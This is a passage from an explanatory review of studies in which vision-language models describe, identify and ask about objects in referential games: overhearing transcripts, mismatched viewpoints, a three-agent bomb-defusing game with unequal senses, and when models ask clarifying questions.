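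Human pairs also produced shorter words. The languages of mixed pairs resembled human ones more than the models' own, so the model seems to have adapted to its partner more than the person did. With the baskets, by contrast, the model changed its English descriptions of familiar objects little to suit its partners.

### Listening in on a conversation

The models in these games took part in the conversation, but an assistant in a home or workplace may also need to follow a conversation between two other people without being able to ask them what they mean. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 80 conversations recorded in 2001. Each of ten pairs of students matched pictures of baskets in four rounds and pictures of dogs in another four. In each round, the speaker described ten targets, and the listener had to find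 them among 13 pictures. All the human listeners found every target.

Seven models read the transcripts and tried to do the same. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 76.5% in the second round with baskets, and Pixtral did worst, with 4.4%. The students scored 100%, but the comparison is a little unfair because they could ask questions. In a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, people who only overheard such conversations scored about 80% in the first round and 90% in the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round scored between 68% and 73%. The best models were therefore not far behind some human overhearers, although those people had listened to different conversations.

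The human overhearers improved over the rounds, but none of the models improved consistently. Wang and colleagues gave two of the models, GPT-4o and an open Qwen model, the correct answers after each round, but this made no significant difference. Giving these two models all four transcripts at once made them worse. GPT-4o's accuracy on baskets fell by 15 percentage points in the second round and 26 in the fourth, even though the earlier transcripts explained the short names that people used later.

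Long transcripts may be part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models the first-round descriptions one object at a time, GPT-4o gained 16 percentage points on dogs and Qwen gained 17 on baskets, but GPT-4o's 4-point gain on baskets was not statistically significant. All seven models predate GPT-5, so these scores don't show how well current models can follow a conversation.

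## Where teams with unequal senses and viewpoints miscommunicate

In most of the games in the previous section, the speaker and the listener saw the same pictures. When they view a room from different sides, "the ball on the left" may mean one ball to the speaker and another to the listener.

### One room, two viewpoints

Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, built a referential game around this problem. Both players stand in a realistic 3D room that contains three balls. The speaker sees the target in blue and the other two balls in red. The listener sees three red balls, so the speaker has to describe where the target is. The speaker can always see where the listener is standing. Guessing would give 33%, and these are the success rates over 1,485 scenes:

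| Speaker | Listener | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 87.6% |
| Person | Ferret, the best of five model listeners | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | Person | 64.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Person | 55.7% |

People often described the ball from their own or the listener's viewpoint, with phrases such as "on your left" or "closest to me". The models mostly related it to other things in the room.

The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5 on the choices its listeners made. It described the target in 200 scenes, and three people chose a ball after reading each description. If a listener chose the wrong ball, the description presumably fitted that ball better than the target. The reward in that case was

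$$p(x\mid \text{chosen ball})-p(x\mid \text{target})$$

where *p* is the probability that the speaker would produce description *x* for that ball. For example, if "the ball by the door" led the listener to the wrong ball, the speaker learned to use the phrase for that ball instead. When the listener was right, the reward was 1.

Success with human listeners rose from 58.9% to 69.3% on new scenes, slightly above GPT-4o's 67.1% but still well below human speakers' 90.6%. The share of descriptions that used the listener's viewpoint rose from 3% to 21%. Descriptions also shrank from 61 tokens to 16, about the length of human ones, although the reward didn't penalise length. Imitating human descriptions of the same 200 scenes worked nearly as well (68.2%), but it requires people to write those descriptions.

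Newer models also have trouble combining two views. In *Communicating about Space*, Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different views of a room and had them talk to each other to answer a question. Human pairs were right 95% of the time and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, 72%. Gemini was 92% accurate at working out which objects both agents could see, but 46% accurate at giving the direction of an object that only its partner could see.

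Having to talk to another copy of themselves lowered two models' scores by 10 to 12 percentage points, but they would have made most of their errors anyway. A single copy of Gemini 3 Flash that received both views scored 78%, compared with 68% for two copies that had to talk. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 65% and 53%.

### When the listener sees more than the speaker

One partner's viewpoint can also hide objects that the other can see. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) had models play the listener in a version of the Director Task, a test psychologists use with people. A partition hides the largest block on a table from the speaker, called the director, who asks for "the largest block". The listener can see every block and should pick the largest one that the director can see.

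Asking the model to first work out which blocks the director can see raised the share of replies that chose the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points in six GPT models. The models mostly listed the visible blocks correctly but then chose the hidden one. The researchers think the question leads a model to interpret the next request from its own point of view. An earlier experiment with a similar design had the opposite result, with correct choices rising from 12% to 59%, so the effect evidently depends heavily on the details of the prompt.

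When Guo and colleagues stated that the director didn't know about the hidden block and meant only visible ones, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct list but still chose the hidden block. That statement nearly gives the answer away, and real partners seldom spell out what they don't know. Even without it, GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model they tested, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies to the question that misled the other models.

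Some models also miss such differences when they follow other people's conversations. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) uses dialogues between people with slightly different maps, so "the parked van" may mean a different landmark to each person. Some of the models overestimated how much the two people had in common.

### Three agents and a bomb

Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, gave agents unequal senses as well as unequal information. Three agents have to defuse a bomb, usually by cutting the right wire:

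- Deaf sees the bomb, and can speak and gesture. It can't hear or touch anything.
- Mute has the manual, which explains which wire to cut. It hears speech and sees gestures but not the bomb, and it can only gesture.
- Blind can feel the bomb and cut its wires. It can hear, speak and gesture, but can't see colours or other agents' gestures.

In a typical game, Deaf tells Mute that the light on the bomb is green. Mute looks up green in the manual and signals the answer to Deaf, who tells Blind which wire to cut. Mute has 42 hand signs, none with a fixed meaning in the game, so the team has to agree on a code. The game ends if Blind cuts the wrong wire or the team runs out of rounds, and the agents don't know how many rounds they have.

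The game has seven families of puzzles. The averages below give equal weight to the seven models that Li and colleagues tested:

| Family | What the team has to deal with | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The colour of the light determines which wire to cut | 65% |
| Carving | The clue is an engraved sign with no common name | 45% |
| Flashing Light | The light changes every round, and the cut must match its colour at that moment | 26% |
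| Flashback | The light flashes a sequence, which later drops out of the agents' history | 29% |
| Shuffle Wires | The remaining wires change places after each correct cut | 71% |
| Haystack | Many parts of the bomb are irrelevant, and touching them is fatal | 45% |
| Bait | Text on the bomb contradicts the manual | 65% |

Each model played 216 games. Gemini 3.8 Flash won 86% of them and Qwen 3.8 Flash won 20%, and the overall average was 49%. Flashing Light was the hardest family of games because messages take time to travel, so the light may have changed by the time Blind hears which wire to cut. In 107 of the 232 games that teams lost in this family, Blind made a cut that would have been right earlier.

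To find out how much of the difficulty came from teamwork, the researchers gave one copy of GPT-5.6 Luna the view of the bomb, the manual and the cutters. It solved 90% of the puzzles alone, compared with 41% for a team of three copies. In the harder Flashing Light puzzles, the single copy won every game and the team won none. In the easier Flashback puzzles, both scored 44%, because a single agent also forgets the early flashes. The overall gap of 49 points is much larger than the 10 to 12 points that Sikarwar and colleagues' models lost when they had to talk to each other. A smaller loss is expected for those models, since they could use ordinary English and didn't have to invent a code.

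### How communication failed

Li and colleagues assigned each of the 771 lost games one decisive error, the mistake whose correction would have let the team win. If no single correction was enough, they chose the earliest mistake that made the game unwinnable. They attributed about 60% of the losses to communication errors and 25% to reasoning errors, such as misreading the manual. In most of the rest, an agent had the right instruction but kept asking for confirmation until time ran out.

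Three runs of a language model, Opus 5, classified every lost game and agreed on 616 of them. Another run settled the disagreements, and a person reviewed nearly all of those cases. The percentages are therefore approximate, and the three runs may also have made some of the same mistakes.

Communication failed in four ways. The most basic was the lack of a shared code. In one lost game, Mute turned the manual's whole table into 21 gestures, numbering the colours and repeating a sign to show each number, but it explained this only in its private reasoning. Deaf mistook the gestures for letters, read the word "THE", and spent the remaining rounds asking for more letters.

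Agents can also misread a code that they have agreed on. In the paper's opening illustration, Mute signals "wire 3", Deaf reads it as "yes", and the bomb goes off. In a real game, Deaf and Mute agreed to spell words using a five-by-five grid of letters. They hadn't agreed how to tell where one letter ended and the next began, so Deaf could read only the start of the message. They noticed the problem, switched to simple questions and won. Misreading a code and having none can be hard to tell apart. The researchers call the game with the 21 gestures a misalignment, their term for misread codes, although the agents in it had never agreed on a code.

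Agents sometimes gave information to the wrong teammate. In one Bait game, Deaf described the bomb to Blind in the first round but never to Mute, the only agent who could look up the answer. Mute learned the colour from Blind in round 8, when time had run out.

Finally, a code can work perfectly and still be too slow. One team, which had to cut three of five wires within 16 rounds, used one sign for "yes" and another for "no". Deaf asked Mute about one wire at a time. Blind made correct cuts in rounds 8 and 13, but time ran out before the third. Finding one of five wires this way takes 2.8 questions on average, whereas a separate sign for each wire would take one message. There were only 18 such losses in the whole experiment.

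The weaker teams mostly failed at the start. Miscommunication caused about three-quarters of losses for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash, usually because the team never established a code. It caused 30% of losses for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lost mostly through wrong answers.

Agents often failed to account for what their teammates could do, although the instructions told them. In 67% of lost games, an agent relied on an ability that a teammate didn't have, for example by naming a colour to Blind. In 19%, an agent spoke to Deaf or gestured to Blind. But agents also did this in 11% of the games they won, so it was often harmless. The researchers didn't check the wins for the other mistakes, so it's hard to tell how much those mattered.

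### A sign with no common name

The Carving puzzles come closest to a referential game. In one version, Blind feels a sign on the bomb and has to describe it so that Mute can find it among the three in the manual. The signs, like tangrams, have no ordinary names. Blind is the speaker, Mute is the listener, and the three signs are the candidates.

Teams won 35% of these games on average, compared with 79% for a Base puzzle that also had three wires and one cut but used the colour of a light as the clue. In the other version, Deaf sees the signs on a keypad, and Blind has to press a key before cutting the wire. Teams won 56% of these games despite the extra action, though they also had four more rounds.

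A team could describe a sign well and still score low, because the answer had to get back to Blind through Deaf. In the version where Blind feels the sign, Deaf can't see it or hear Blind describe it, so Deaf has to interpret Mute's gestures with little idea of what the other two are discussing. Across the Carving family, sending information to the wrong teammate accounted for about twice its usual share of losses. Success ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna won every Carving game alone but only 44% as a team.

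### Hints, reasoning time and copies of one model

Explaining how to cooperate didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model the researchers tested with hints. Its success rate was 40.7% both with no hints and with general advice to consider what a teammate can perceive. More specific advice reduced it to 30.1%. The most detailed hints, which listed who could receive what and included an instruction for Deaf to start by inventing a code, reduced it to 20.8%. With these hints, teams made fewer fatal mistakes (37 instead of 62) but ran out of time in 134 games instead of 66, so the procedure may have been too slow.

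The ranking of the models also depended on how long they could reason. Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for three of the seven models to save money, and two of those three came last. When they let Qwen 3.8 Flash reason without a limit, its success rose from 20% to 60%, higher than all but two of the other models. Some of the apparent differences in teamwork therefore come from the settings. The experiment also left out the most capable models and had no human teams for comparison.

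All three agents in a team were copies of the same model, which probably made it easier to agree on a code. In one Haystack game between copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, Mute sent three colour words in Morse code without warning. Deaf recognised the code, and the team won in three rounds. But the agents in the game with the misunderstood table were also copies of Terra, so even identical agents can't always guess each other's codes. Teams of different models would probably find it harder still.

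### Asking instead of guessing

Tang and colleagues' listeners had to choose after a single description. A listener that can ask questions could avoid some errors if it notices when a description is ambiguous, but many models don't notice by default. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models questions such as "What is the man holding?" about pictures with several men. The models almost never asked which man the question was about.

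Telling the models to ask when in doubt helped, though by very different amounts. The researchers also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards those associated with asking. They tested both methods on these questions and on a similar task where the model was supposed to answer for every man the question might mean. Combining instructions and steering made the models respond to the ambiguity in 86% of unclear questions, but the models also treated 66% of clear questions as ambiguous. Using a classifier to choose whether to steer the models towards or away from asking lowered these figures to 74% and 17%. Riedler and colleagues didn't answer the models' questions, so their experiment doesn't show whether asking led to better answers. The questions for the clarification task came from *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025), which trains models to ask instead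 of steering them.

People don't ask about every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in a Minecraft-like world. The builders directly questioned none of the 16 ambiguous references to objects, whereas the language model Llama 3.3 70B questioned five. The builders preferred to build something and then ask "like that?". This works well when a mistake is easy to undo, but it would be a bad strategy when a mistake could cause serious harm.

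Referential games can be used to test whether models ask questions at the right time. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that people had written to pick out one of three grids of coloured squares, and told the models to ask if they were unsure. GPT-5 mini asked in 13% of rounds. When it had no option to ask, it got 71% of those same rounds right, compared with 91% of all rounds, so it tended to ask about the difficult ones. Perfect answers to its questions could have raised its accuracy by nearly four points (29% of 13%), which would have removed less than half of its errors. The smaller of two Qwen2.5-VL models hardly ever asked. The larger one asked in 24% of rounds, but its questions were only loosely related to how often it was wrong.

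Getting answers to its questions didn't help the larger Qwen model. Only 42% of its 116 questions were relevant to the task. Others were vague, such as asking which grid the speaker meant. One of the researchers answered every relevant question and replied to the rest with a clearer description. Accuracy on these rounds fell from 78% to 74%, a difference of about four rounds, while the model became slightly more confident. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents would succeed about 15 percentage points more often on tasks with unclear goals, and 8 points more often on tasks with unclear context, if they received the information they asked for. Ali and colleagues' result suggests that such estimates may be too optimistic for a model that can't use the answers well.

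Newer models seem to benefit more. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight models as listeners with dogs, baskets and tangrams. Some rounds began with a full human description, others with only a vague detail from it, and others with no description at all, so that the listener had to rely on yes/no questions. GPT-5.4 answered the questions. These are the accuracies for four of the listeners:

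| Listener | Full description, no questions | Full description and questions | Vague detail and questions | Yes/no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.6% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 21.6% |

Letting the listener ask questions about a full description raised accuracy by one to four points for seven of the eight models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 could also make up for a vague description by asking questions. GPT-5.4 Mini asked the fewest questions and lost the most accuracy when the description was vague. All the models did worst when they had only yes/no questions, because the listener then has to choose questions that divide the candidates well. In principle, five such questions are enough to single out one of 32 images, and there were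 never more than 18 candidates.

A listener that had already chosen could change its answer, but did so in under 2% of cases. Of 49 changes, 26 corrected an error, 5 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 18 replaced one wrong answer with another. Models were often more confident than their accuracy justified, especially when they started with little information, and this may be one reason they so rarely changed their answers.

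The conversations about rooms show a similar weakness. Sikarwar and colleagues used a language model to find conversations in which the partners went wrong and check whether they recovered. Human pairs recovered in 79% of these, Gemini 3 Pro in 28% and Qwen3-VL in 8%. Human pairs also used less than half as many words as the average model pair. The people soon agreed on a few landmarks that both could see and described everything else relative to them, while Gemini 3 Pro kept bringing up new objects until the end.
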